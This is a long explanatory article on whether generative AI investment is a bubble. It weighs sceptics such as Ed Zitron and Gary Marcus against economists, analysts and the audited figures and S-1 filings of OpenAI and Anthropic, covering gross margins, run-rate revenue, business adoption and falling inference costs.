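# Rebuttals to the AI bubble case from economists, investors and AI optimists

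## What do the AI bubble sceptics claim, and who disputes it?

The AI bubble debate concerns the money going into generative AI, the software behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which produces text, images and computer code. A bubble is a period in which prices or investment far exceed what later earnings can justify. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, cite a Goldman Sachs model that estimates AI-related capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and their chips) at about $765 billion for 2026. Sceptics argue that much of this money will never be earned back. Their critics point to company accounts, user numbers, falling prices and the sceptics' forecasting record.

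### Two sceptics with different cases

Ed Zitron is probably the most widely cited sceptic. He writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, hosts the podcast *Better Offline* and runs a small public relations firm, EZPR. The newsletter has more than 80,000 subscribers, according to a WIRED profile excerpted in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026). EZPR's clients are mostly tech companies, some of them in AI, as Longreads (2025) pointed out when recommending the same profile, so he earns money from the industry while drawing an audience by attacking it. In *AI’s Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Bateman and Zitron (2025) discuss how he came to the subject. When OpenAI briefly fired Sam Altman in November 2023, the staff's devotion to Altman struck Zitron as cult-like. In June 2024 he read that OpenAI could lose $5 billion that year, and company finances have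 been the core of his case ever since.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who came to the bubble case from the technical side, has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might turn out to be a financial dud. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) again argues that the labs all train similar models by similar methods on similar data, so none of them can hold a lead for long. Without a lasting advantage over rivals, which investors call a moat, Marcus argues that the labs fall into price wars and profits stay out of reach, especially since the models remain unreliable. This argument would hold even if all of Zitron's published cost figures were wrong, because a price war can ruin a company that today makes money on each sale.

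### Five claims inside the bubble case

The two men's writing contains at least five separate claims, though readers tend to take it as a single verdict on AI. Evidence against one claim often does not affect the others.

One claim is that the models have stopped improving. Zitron wrote in July 2024 that generative AI was peaking or had already peaked. In November 2025 he told Bateman that developers were running out of good training data and that current models were "pretty much what they're always gonna be like". Evidence against this would be newer models doing work that older ones could not, preferably on tests fixed beforehand, and there is plenty of it. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026) judges progress between 2024 and 2026 to have been much faster than in the two years before, by almost every metric, and puts the cost of GPT-4-level performance at about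 a thousandth of what it was when OpenAI released that model. The claim is wrong about the technology. Marcus makes a more careful claim, that the models may be improving but perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions being invested. It is also unclear who gains from the improvement. In Krugman's *bubbel trubbel* (2026), a discussion of the bubble question with fellow economists Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman, Furman said that the better the models get, the more often an older one is good enough, which is a problem for the sellers.

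For Zitron the centre of the case has been that customers cost more to serve than they pay. The cost in question is inference, which means running a trained model to answer users, as opposed to training it in the first place. He told Bateman that OpenAI had spent $12.4 billion on inference from the start of 2024 to the end of September 2025, and that this was two or three times what the company took in. (He had to work out the revenue indirectly, from the 20 percent share that OpenAI pays to Microsoft.)

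Gross margin decides this point. It is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers and before research, marketing and administration. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and costs $12 to serve, the gross margin is 40 percent, and every million subscribers contribute $8 million a month towards fixed costs such as training the next model. If each subscriber costs $30 to serve, every million subscribers lose the company $10 million a month, and growth brings it closer to bankruptcy. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who has written a book on the AI industry, sets out this logic in Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* and says Zitron's case depends on the claim more than any other.

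Audited accounts showing a positive gross margin would count against Zitron's claim. Falling prices alone would not, because Zitron says the cuts are subsidies, and a company with patient investors can cut prices even if its costs don't fall. A single heavy user wouldn't prove him right either. Zitron has pointed to people who use $1,000 to $2,000 of computing in a week on a $200-a-month plan. The Argument replies that the average customer is what matters, since an all-you-can-eat restaurant probably loses money on its hungriest guests too.

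Zitron has also come to doubt OpenAI's revenue figures. In *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew* (Where's Your Ed At, 2025), he questioned Altman's remark that the company's 2025 revenue was well above $13 billion, because he had estimated about $8 billion through the end of September. By 2026 he was comparing OpenAI to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in a fraud. He said he would bet that OpenAI counts free usage as sales, but admitted he had no proof.

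Some of this suspicion comes from run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, for instance 28 days of sales multiplied by 13. OpenAI announced at the end of March 2026 that it was taking in $2 billion a month, a run-rate of $24 billion. A run-rate can be accurate and still make a company look better than it is, because a fast-growing company will have booked far less than that over the previous twelve months, and a company whose customers leave may never book that much. Audited accounts that matched the company's public statements would count against the charge of falsehood, and Nick Heer, in Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, argues that the OpenAI figures Zitron himself later obtained are audited and do match.

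Sceptics also claim that few businesses gain anything from AI. Marcus cites studies that found little return on investment, and what he calls the Klarna effect, in which companies make extravagant claims for AI and later rehire people. Zitron says he has looked for real examples of businesses doing things with Claude and found mostly announcements. When Anthropic announced 300,000 business subscriptions, he reasonably asked what that was supposed to mean. User counts are weak evidence against either man, because employees may open a chatbot only because a manager insists on it. Tsai quotes a reader who defends Zitron by making this complaint about "AI-first" companies. Better evidence would be customers renewing at full price after their trial budget runs out, or measurements of the same work done with and without the tools.

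The Argument bases its own answer on programming. In 2024, 1.9 million people worked in programming in the United States at a median salary of about $130,000, or roughly $250 billion a year in total. If each of them produced 10% more, the extra output would be worth about $25 billion. That would be a real gain for businesses, but it is small beside $765 billion of capital expenditure. The magazine concedes that if AI stops getting better, coding alone is probably too small a market to justify the planned construction.

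The remaining claim is that the investment cannot be earned back. Bernstein, a former White House economist, and his co-author Ryan Cummings stated it most plainly in the newsletter econjared in October 2025. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta planned $335 billion of capital expenditure that year, and only a small share of their earnings came from AI. Nir Kaissar, a Bloomberg columnist, had argued that the comparison with the dot-com years fails because today's giants are so profitable. The seven largest technology companies earned a 68 percent return on shareholders' equity, more than double what the leading firms earned at the height of the dot-com boom. Bernstein and Cummings accept these numbers but consider them irrelevant, since nearly all of that profit, apart from Nvidia's, comes from advertising, ordinary cloud services and shopping. Evidence against their claim would have to show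 that AI itself earns enough profit to cover the cost of the chips and buildings within their working lives, and nobody can have that evidence yet for a data centre that opened this year.

### Useful technology, unsound investment

Someone can believe that the models are improving, that the revenues are real and that customers are glad to pay, and still expect investors to lose money. In the late 1990s investors correctly expected the internet to transform commerce, but they bought shares in companies with little revenue, including the online pet shop Pets.com, which went under.

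Financial economists split an asset's price into two parts, which Wang and Chen write as P = F + B. F is the fundamental value, meaning the cash the asset will pay out in future, discounted for time and risk. B is the extra that buyers pay because they hope to sell to someone else for more. In the simplest version of the theory, B has to keep growing at the rate of return investors require, or nobody would want to hold the asset. Nobody can observe F, so an analyst who finds a price far above their estimate of it may have found a bubble, or may have underestimated how much the company will grow. This is why even people who think AI is a bubble hedge. Cummings, for example, told Tech Policy Press that a bubble is "much more likely than not" and that no one can say so definitively in advance.

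Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in parts of the industry. They see the strongest fundamentals in the large public infrastructure companies, which already have revenue and high margins, and the weakest in privately held model developers, application start-ups with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects.

Whether AI is useful, whether the companies selling it can make a profit, and whether the money invested in it will be earned back are separate questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how the answers can differ. Customers found it worth paying for, and the research group Epoch AI, in what it called an educated guess, put its gross margin at about 30 percent, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving those customers. But by the same estimate, GPT-5 did not bring in enough to repay its development cost before a successor replaced it.

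### Who stands where

Economists disagree about whether AI is a bubble. Bernstein calls it "probably a bubble" but also expects it to raise productivity a good deal. He told Krugman that he had sold some of his holdings in the sector. Krugman is unsure, and often points out that the big spenders of the dot-com era captured little of the gain. Furman keeps his savings in a global stock fund, which he admits amounts to betting that there is no bubble. He is wary of his own judgement here because he called Tesla a bubble in April 2017, and the shares have since risen about 2,000 percent.

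Gary Gensler, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, under President Biden, has been blunter. *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is “Already a Bubble”* (Wilkins, 2026) reports he told CNN in November 2026 that AI is already a bubble and that a downturn will start before the 2028 election. In *Agents of Tech* (Power and Consequences, 2026), on his own site, he expects "some breakage" within 18 to 30 months. Gensler is more a regulator and former banker than an academic economist; MIT Sloan (2026) describes him as a professor of the practice who previously worked at Goldman Sachs. His argument doesn't depend on a low opinion of the technology. He says capital markets fund infrastructure before the revenue arrives, as they did with electricity and the internet, and that at some point the spending levels off and shrinks.

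Tyler Cowen of George Mason University, whom Wladawsky-Berger quotes on his blog, disagrees with the sceptics. He calls it premature to write off AI valuations as a bubble, because many so-called bubbles pay off in the long run. Amazon's shares took years to recover from the dot-com crash, then rose far above their old peak. But Pets.com's shares never recovered, and a buyer in 2026 cannot know which of the two companies their own investment will resemble. The economists Mohamed El-Erian and Michael Spence, whom Wladawsky-Berger also quotes, describe a "rational bubble", in which some investors lose but the economy as a whole ends up better off. They defend the boom while accepting a good part of the sceptics' case.

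Ed Yardeni of Yardeni Research is among the calmer market analysts. In 财联社's *前SEC主席重磅研判：AI确是泡沫，或在2028年大选前破裂并引发衰退* (2026), a Chinese newswire report on Gensler's warning, Yardeni calls the market a "self-correcting bubble", in which worry about high prices helps to hold them down. He adds that chipmakers' shares are cheaper, relative to earnings, than the wider market. This is reassuring only if the earnings last, and they come largely from other companies' capital expenditure. Professional investors seem to see the problem. HedgeCo Insights' *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that 52 percent of fund managers in Bank of America's November 2026 survey expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months. Hyperscalers are the few very large cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, that build most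 AI data centres. In the same survey, according to EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026), 34 percent named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk, meaning an unlikely but severe one. Only 3 percent predicted a recession, and the managers as a group still held more technology shares than their benchmarks call for.

The optimists with the most at stake run the AI companies. Epoch AI did its GPT-5 estimate partly because it would not take Altman or Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at their word on whether models pay for themselves. Azeem Azhar, a technology analyst who does not run an AI lab, also thinks the spending can make sense. Krugman has discussed it with him and mentions Azhar's arguments as one reason for his own doubt.

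Zitron's most persistent critics, however, are not optimists, and their objections are harder to attribute to self-interest. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu scored Zitron's forecasts and found them wrong on roughly everything. Luu, a programmer who once reviewed futurists' overexcited predictions in a similar way, says he has no strong position for or against AI progress. He discloses that he owns index funds and some early-stage investments with less AI in them than most, and that he once failed a phone interview at an AI lab. Heer thinks the industry has enough boosters already and wants better-qualified critics than Zitron. Lovely has a book to sell, but its subtitle calls for stopping the AI companies' race to replace people. He says he never claimed that OpenAI has a good or sustainable business. He objects that the bubble story comforts people who would like AI to go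 away, while he fears that AI will work and bring lost jobs, more concentrated power and dangers he considers far graver than a market crash.

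## Are the revenues real, and do customers pay more than they cost to serve?

Zitron claims that inference alone costs OpenAI two or three times its revenue. For a long time, outsiders couldn't properly check this because OpenAI is private and publishes no accounts. In June 2026 a source leaked him the company's audited figures for 2024 and 2025, which the Financial Times verified. He published the main figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

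| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| Administration | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

Lovely's rebuttal in Obsolete relies only on the first two rows. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $7.5 billion serving customers. That left $5.57 billion, a gross margin of 43 percent, up from 28 percent in 2024.

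But OpenAI's fixed costs for research, marketing and administration came to $26.48 billion in 2025. At a 43 percent margin, it would have needed about $62 billion of revenue to cover them, nearly five times what it had. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes these costs stay the same as revenue grows, when research spending rose about two and a half times in a year and marketing fivefold. Lovely doesn't dispute any of this.

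OpenAI's accounts show total costs of $34 billion, or 2.6 times revenue, so Zitron's ratio of "two or three times" was about right for the whole company but badly wrong for inference. At even twice revenue, inference would have cost $26 billion in 2025, nearly everything OpenAI spent on serving customers and research combined, including researchers' pay.

### Could inference be hiding in another line?

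One discrepancy does support Zitron. He had earlier reported, from other documents, that OpenAI spent $12.4 billion on inference up to September 2025, but its audited cost of revenue for all of 2024 and 2025 is only $10.15 billion. In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble Vol. 2*, he had noticed the same problem in figures for the first half of 2025, when his documents showed $5.022 billion of inference spending and press reports put the entire cost of revenue at $2.5 billion. He wrote that he could find no explanation. If his documents are right, OpenAI records some of its inference spending outside cost of revenue.

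Many sceptics suspect that AI companies treat free users as a form of advertising and count the computing they use as a marketing expense. A commenter on Obsolete pointed out that two Chinese labs did something like this in their filings. Lovely replied by citing an April 2026 report from The Information that OpenAI includes free users' inference in its cost of revenue by default, while Anthropic leaves it out and lists it separately. If that is correct, OpenAI's 43 percent margin already includes the cost of serving free users, so its margin on subscribers alone must be higher. In February 2026, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers.

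Even if The Information is wrong, the 2025 margin would be about minus 1 percent at worst, which is roughly break-even. That figure counts all sales and marketing spending as cost of revenue, including salespeople and advertisements.

Payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing, allow a tighter estimate. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* calculates that Microsoft received 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue but only 9 percent, or $527 million, of its sales and marketing spending. If OpenAI bought computing for free users from the same mix of suppliers as its other computing, sales and marketing includes perhaps $650 million of computing for free users. Moving that amount to cost of revenue lowers the margin to about 38 percent.

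The missing inference seems more likely to be in research spending. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research in 2025, which Zitron takes to be mostly the cost of training. But researchers also run models to test them and to produce answers used to train the next model, and that work could reasonably appear as inference on a computing bill. This would explain the gap without any customer costing more than they pay. The published figures cannot confirm this, and sceptics are entitled to ask OpenAI for the breakdown. But the gross profit would disappear only if more than half of the research bill were customer inference recorded under the wrong heading, in accounts that an auditor approved.

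The accounts also provide evidence on whether OpenAI's sales are genuine. They confirm press reports of $3.7 billion in revenue for 2024, when Zitron had calculated a minimum of $2.469 billion from Microsoft's share. Altman had put 2025 revenue at "well more" than $13 billion, but it was $13.07 billion. About 9 percent of that came from SoftBank and Microsoft, which both own stakes in OpenAI. If a strict sceptic excluded the revenue from these investors but kept every cost, the margin would still be 37 percent.

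Outside analysts have also erred by being too optimistic. FutureSearch (2024) estimated that OpenAI's API, which sells developers direct access to its models, had a gross margin of around 75 percent in mid-2024, but later called its own conclusion too optimistic. Reasoning models use far more tokens (the small units of text by which companies measure and bill usage) on each question, so an answer can become more expensive to produce even as each token gets cheaper.

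Zitron was also right about Anthropic for a time. He cites The Information's report that the company's gross margin in 2024 was minus 109 percent, or minus 94 percent counting only paying customers. At the second figure, Anthropic spent nearly two dollars to serve those customers for every dollar they paid. CNBC had reported a margin of plus 38 percent in September of that year, so he has some reason to distrust margins that reach the press through investors. By 2025, according to The Information, both companies had margins of around 40 percent.

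### The cost of the next model

Several of Lovely's readers largely set inference aside and made a better argument. They argued that a lab that stops training new models falls behind within months, so research is more like a recurring cost than a one-time investment. Treating all research as a direct cost gives OpenAI a 2025 gross margin of minus 104 percent. In the Obsolete comments, Lovely answered that this is a different claim from the one Zitron kept making, and that revenue is growing faster than these costs. He is right on both counts, as the same calculation for 2024 gives minus 183 percent. When one reader asked why revenue should keep growing faster than a cost that Lovely admits may never go away, he conceded that it might not.

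In Epoch AI's estimate for a single model, GPT-5, marketing and staff costs used up nearly all of the gross profit, leaving OpenAI's operating margin close to zero before research costs. Epoch AI still preferred gross margin as a guide to the long run because marketing costs usually grow more slowly than sales. In 2025, however, OpenAI's sales and marketing costs rose more than five times, while its revenue rose three and a half times.

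GPT-5 failed to repay its development cost partly because it had so little time to do so. A repost of the Epoch AI text, *Inside OpenAI's unit economics* (2026), says Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the base model within three months, and compares frontier models to infrastructure that loses its value very quickly. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, nl, objects that OpenAI should spread some of the development cost over the later GPT-5 versions. That is fair if those versions reused the work. Spreading the cost would improve GPT-5's own result but would not change the company's $20.92 billion operating loss.

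### Did Anthropic invent its revenue?

Zitron says the labs lose money, and in June 2026 he also argued on the Newcomer Podcast's *Ed Zitron Unfiltered on OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) that both companies are running a deliberate con. He suspected Anthropic partly because the figures for its revenue, listed in Where's Your Ed At's *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, didn't seem to fit together. In February 2026 Anthropic gave its annualised revenue as $14 billion, and in early March Amodei said it was $19 billion. Days later the chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, declared under oath that the company had brought in revenue "exceeding $5 billion to date". The Information had reported $4.5 billion for 2025 alone.

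Anthropic's S-1 makes it possible to test this. Companies file an S-1, which includes audited annual accounts, with US regulators before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reported on the first version, filed on October 26. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported on the amendment filed a week later, which added the third quarter. The 2026 figures are unaudited, but a company is legally liable for false statements in an S-1.

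Subtracting the second quarter's $11.555 billion from the first half's $16.286 billion leaves $4.731 billion for the first quarter, an average of $1.58 billion a month. The February claim implied about $1.17 billion a month and the March claim $1.58 billion. Those are about the numbers one would expect from a company growing that fast, with a weak January and a strong March. Rao's statement is less satisfactory. "Exceeding $5 billion" sets only a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the filing, but if The Information's figure for 2025 was right, the true total by then was probably nearer $7 billion. That makes $5 billion an oddly low figure to choose, and one would hardly expect it from a company inventing sales.

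The filing also reports how much Anthropic spends on computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the first-half total. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives the second-quarter figures, and Sacra, a research firm, gives those for the third. The first-quarter figures below are the first-half totals minus the second-quarter figures.

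| 2026, $ billion | Revenue | Computing | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.40 | −1.7 |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.08 | +1.0 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.72 | −0.6 |

Sacra warns that this ratio does not establish a gross margin, because Anthropic's computing bill covers more than serving customers. The ratio therefore overstates the computing cost of serving them. Even if the entire bill is charged to customers, 52 percent of revenue remains in the second quarter and 42 percent in the third, before other direct costs such as cloud partners' commissions. The claim that customers cost more to serve than they pay is wrong for Anthropic in 2026.

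Anthropic's filing showed a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). When the company's value rises, the shares it owes the lenders become more valuable, and the company records the increase as a loss although no cash leaves the business. Over the same six months, Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash.

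There are still reasons to question some of the revenue. Nolan reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's sales in the first nine months of 2026. Between 5 and 7 percent of the year's revenue came from customers Anthropic later found to be breaking its usage policies. That revenue is real, but Anthropic will lose some of it if it enforces its policies.

### Run-rates and partner sales

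Sceptics have a better case against the figures the labs release between audits. In late September 2026 Axios reported OpenAI's annualised revenue as nearly $70 billion, but in October the Financial Times reported that it was $50 billion. *Annualized Enron Rate* (Zitron, 2026) quotes the newspaper's explanation of the error. Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners (gross), while OpenAI counts only its own share (net). Investors had scaled OpenAI's number up to compare the two, according to a person close to the company. But OpenAI itself had described the $70 billion as net when the newspaper asked in September, which is hard to excuse.

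Checking the reported quarterly revenue would have exposed the mistake. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), a Chinese business site's account of OpenAI's troubles, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, which puts OpenAI's at about $10 billion, or an average of $3.3 billion a month. A $50 billion run-rate requires $4.2 billion a month, which is plausible at the end of a quarter in which sales grew by nearly half, but a $70 billion run-rate requires $5.8 billion a month.

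Counting revenue gross also inflates Anthropic's total, but not by much. Zitron cites Reuters figures that 47 percent of its 2025 revenue came through Google and Amazon, which keep 16 percent of those sales. Deducting their cut would lower total revenue by about 7.5 percent. If the same proportions held in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's $17 billion would become $15.7 billion, still more than one and a half times OpenAI's revenue.

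Zitron objects that a company can pick its best period to calculate a run-rate, and that customers who pay by use haven't committed to spending anything next month. Willison (2026) quotes Reuters Breakingviews as saying that Anthropic multiplies 28 days of usage sales by 13 and adds twelve months of subscriptions. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) notes that most of the company's revenue comes from usage, so most of its run-rate is a forecast. That forecast has held up so far. Anthropic told investors in August that its run-rate had reached $65 billion, and its third-quarter revenue works out to $68 billion a year. OpenAI wouldn't tell Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, how it calculates its own run-rate.

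### Fixed bills and slower growth

The S-1 did not change Zitron's mind. *Exit Liquidity* (Zitron, 2026) accused Anthropic of "intentionally misleading investors at a scale unseen in the history of IPOs". By then his complaint was about the future. He wrote that Anthropic had signed over $430 billion of obligations that it cannot cancel, which made it "a completely different company" from the one that made money in the second quarter.

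This is weak as an accusation of fraud because the obligations were in the filing. Rijo noticed that the first version left the total commitment blank, but the amendment, filed before the shares went on sale, gave it as $895.4 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this figure excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments.

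It is much better as a warning to investors. Spread evenly over the contracts' two decades, $895.4 billion is about $45 billion a year, not far above the $39 billion annual rate at which Anthropic was already buying computing in the third quarter. But the payments probably won't be even, and Tully found that 70 percent of the $630 billion of contracts in the first filing were binding whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Lovely's argument works because the cost of serving customers rises and falls with sales. But once a company has reserved computing years ahead, a shortfall in customers leaves it paying for idle machines, and a healthy gross margin can shrink quickly.

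Anthropic's third-quarter results show why it signed anyway. The company blames its $567 million operating loss mainly on $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than long-term capacity, and on $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that quarterly growth also slowed, from 144 percent to 47 percent. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Mowshowitz (2026), who reads the filing favourably in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concedes a rough patch, though he expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

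OpenAI's position is worse. At the end of November its revenue run-rate was about $50 billion, unchanged from two months earlier and 20 percent below its internal target. Forlini cites reports that attribute this partly to the poor reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. The company points out that its enterprise run-rate doubled in the third quarter, and on December 2 it announced more than 100 million paying ChatGPT users. But Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts its latest quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion. With revenue of about $10 billion, that means it had costs of about $23 billion in three months, compared with $34 billion in all of 2025.

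OpenAI can carry such losses for a while. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure is 80 percent more than it forecast at the start of the year. A source familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for about three years at that pace. Raising more has become harder. Huxiu reports that OpenAI cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised about $11 billion by November 6.

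## Is there enough demand to pay for the investment?

Even if AI companies make money on each customer, they may not have enough customers to repay the cost of the data centres. Optimists often point to user numbers. OpenAI gave its total as 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. A month later Alphabet said Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, as PPC Land (2026) reported. (A monthly count is looser, because it includes people who open the app once in four weeks.)

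Plenty of people want the product, but most of them don't pay for it. In December, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had 100 million paying users, about 8 percent of the 1.2 billion total users it had in September. That share was between 5 and 6 percent in February. If all 1.2 billion paid $20 a month, OpenAI would take in $288 billion a year. That would be a very large sum for one company, but only about an eighth of the lowest figure that the economists Bernstein and Cummings think the industry needs by 2030.

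Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that Americans got $172 billion a year of benefit from generative AI beyond what they paid for it, 54 percent more than a year earlier. Shareholders gain from that benefit only if AI companies find a way to charge users for it or show them advertising. Most of the money to pay for the investment will probably have to come from businesses.

### How many businesses pay, and how much

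Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of firms whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. A firm counts as a user whether or not it paid. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of firms using AI at 17 to 20 percent between December 2025 and May 2026. TechInformed gives just over 21 percent for the second quarter of 2026. Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026), so combining older Census figures with these would exaggerate the growth in AI use.

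The share of firms using AI, about one in five, looks low partly because the survey counts a two-person shop the same as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by Census researchers, reports that weighting firms by employment raises the share from 18 percent to 32 percent. In August data from *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, about a fifth of the smallest firms used AI, compared with more than a third of the largest.

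Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, measures AI adoption by payments instead. It counts a business as an adopter if it paid anything for an AI product that month. Of the more than 85,000 American firms in the Ramp AI Index, 55.9 percent had adopted AI by September 2026, up 12.1 percentage points in a year. The index misses free use, so it could understate adoption, but Ramp's customers may well be keener on new software than most firms, which could overstate it. In March, Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) reported adoption at 50.4 percent by its own measure and 18.9 percent by the government's.

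AI use looks more widespread in surveys of workers than in surveys of firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites the Real-Time Population Survey, in which about 41 percent of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. At the time, about 18 percent of firms reported using AI. Both figures can be true because large firms employ many of the workers and some people use a chatbot without telling their manager.

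These percentages are a poor guide to revenue, because spending is extremely uneven. The median firm that pays for AI spends $15.70 per employee per month, according to Ramp, while the top 1 percent spend a median of $9,567.53. At the median rate, 100 million employees would bring in about $19 billion a year. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, says the top 1 percent provide the vast majority of the model companies' business revenue. Investors need to know whether ordinary firms will start to spend like the top 1 percent.

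Kharazian reported in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that spending per employee in the top 1 percent had fallen 9.7 percent in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. He warned that late transactions could change the figures. Ramp's next release put August at $8,568, above the original July figure, and September higher still. The July figure may also have been revised up, but the reported dip is poor evidence of weakening demand.

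### Do businesses get anything back?

Firms will keep paying for AI tools only if the tools earn back their cost. On this question, sceptics most often cite *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT's NANDA project, which found that 95 percent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The report is based on a review of about 300 publicly described AI projects, interviews with people at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders.

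The 95 percent figure is weaker than it sounds because it covers only custom tools built for particular tasks and includes organisations that never tried them. About 60 percent of organisations had looked into such tools, 20 percent had run a pilot and 5 percent had put one into successful use, so one in four of those that ran a pilot succeeded. Ordinary chatbots did better, with about 40 percent of organisations deploying them, but in the report's judgement they helped individual workers more than company profits. The sample was small and not random, and NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, the sort of system the report recommends. The report is reasonable evidence that companies found custom AI hard to install in early 2025, but it can't support a claim about 95 percent of businesses in late 2026.

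Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, makes a stronger case from company accounts. In October 2026 he wrote that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" to corporate America outside technology, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*. Slok found that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker are rising at the seven largest technology companies but flat at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 share index. The margins he relies on, which Fortune (2026) had reported in July, went from about 15 percent to 25 percent at the seven between early 2023 and early 2026 and stayed near 10 percent at the others. He also finds no lift from AI in national productivity statistics.

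Averages can't establish that the gain is "zero". A firm that spends $188 a year per employee, Ramp's median, could earn that back five times over and still gain less than $1,000 a worker, which is hard to see in a large company's accounts. Competition can also force firms to pass savings on to customers, leaving margins unchanged. But that doesn't explain flat revenue per worker, where some of the gain should probably show if AI were already making most office staff much more productive. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This may help explain why better test scores haven't yet led to profits at ordinary companies.

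Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, expects the payoff to come. Lichtenberg reports Hatzius's finding that employment growth is now weaker in US non-manufacturing industries where more firms use AI. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect early on if firms were beginning to save labour. Slok replies that mainstream companies have started to treat AI as a cost to control and see no need for the newest model. A payoff in 2035 may be too late for the people who financed the data centres.

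### Cheaper answers and bigger bills

Optimists also argue that AI is getting cheaper so quickly that customers will keep finding more uses for it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam with OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

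The exact rate at which prices fall is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Roodman and Bye find that the price of achieving a given score falls by 66 percent a quarter when the score is new and by 32 percent a quarter two years later, perhaps because companies can briefly charge a premium for new levels of performance.

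A reader of the Epoch AI article, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the fall in price came from investors subsidising customers. Subsidies probably explain little of it. Selling at half of cost halves the price only once, while the science exam became more than 700 times cheaper. OpenAI's gross margin also rose in 2025, which would be unlikely if the subsidy were growing.

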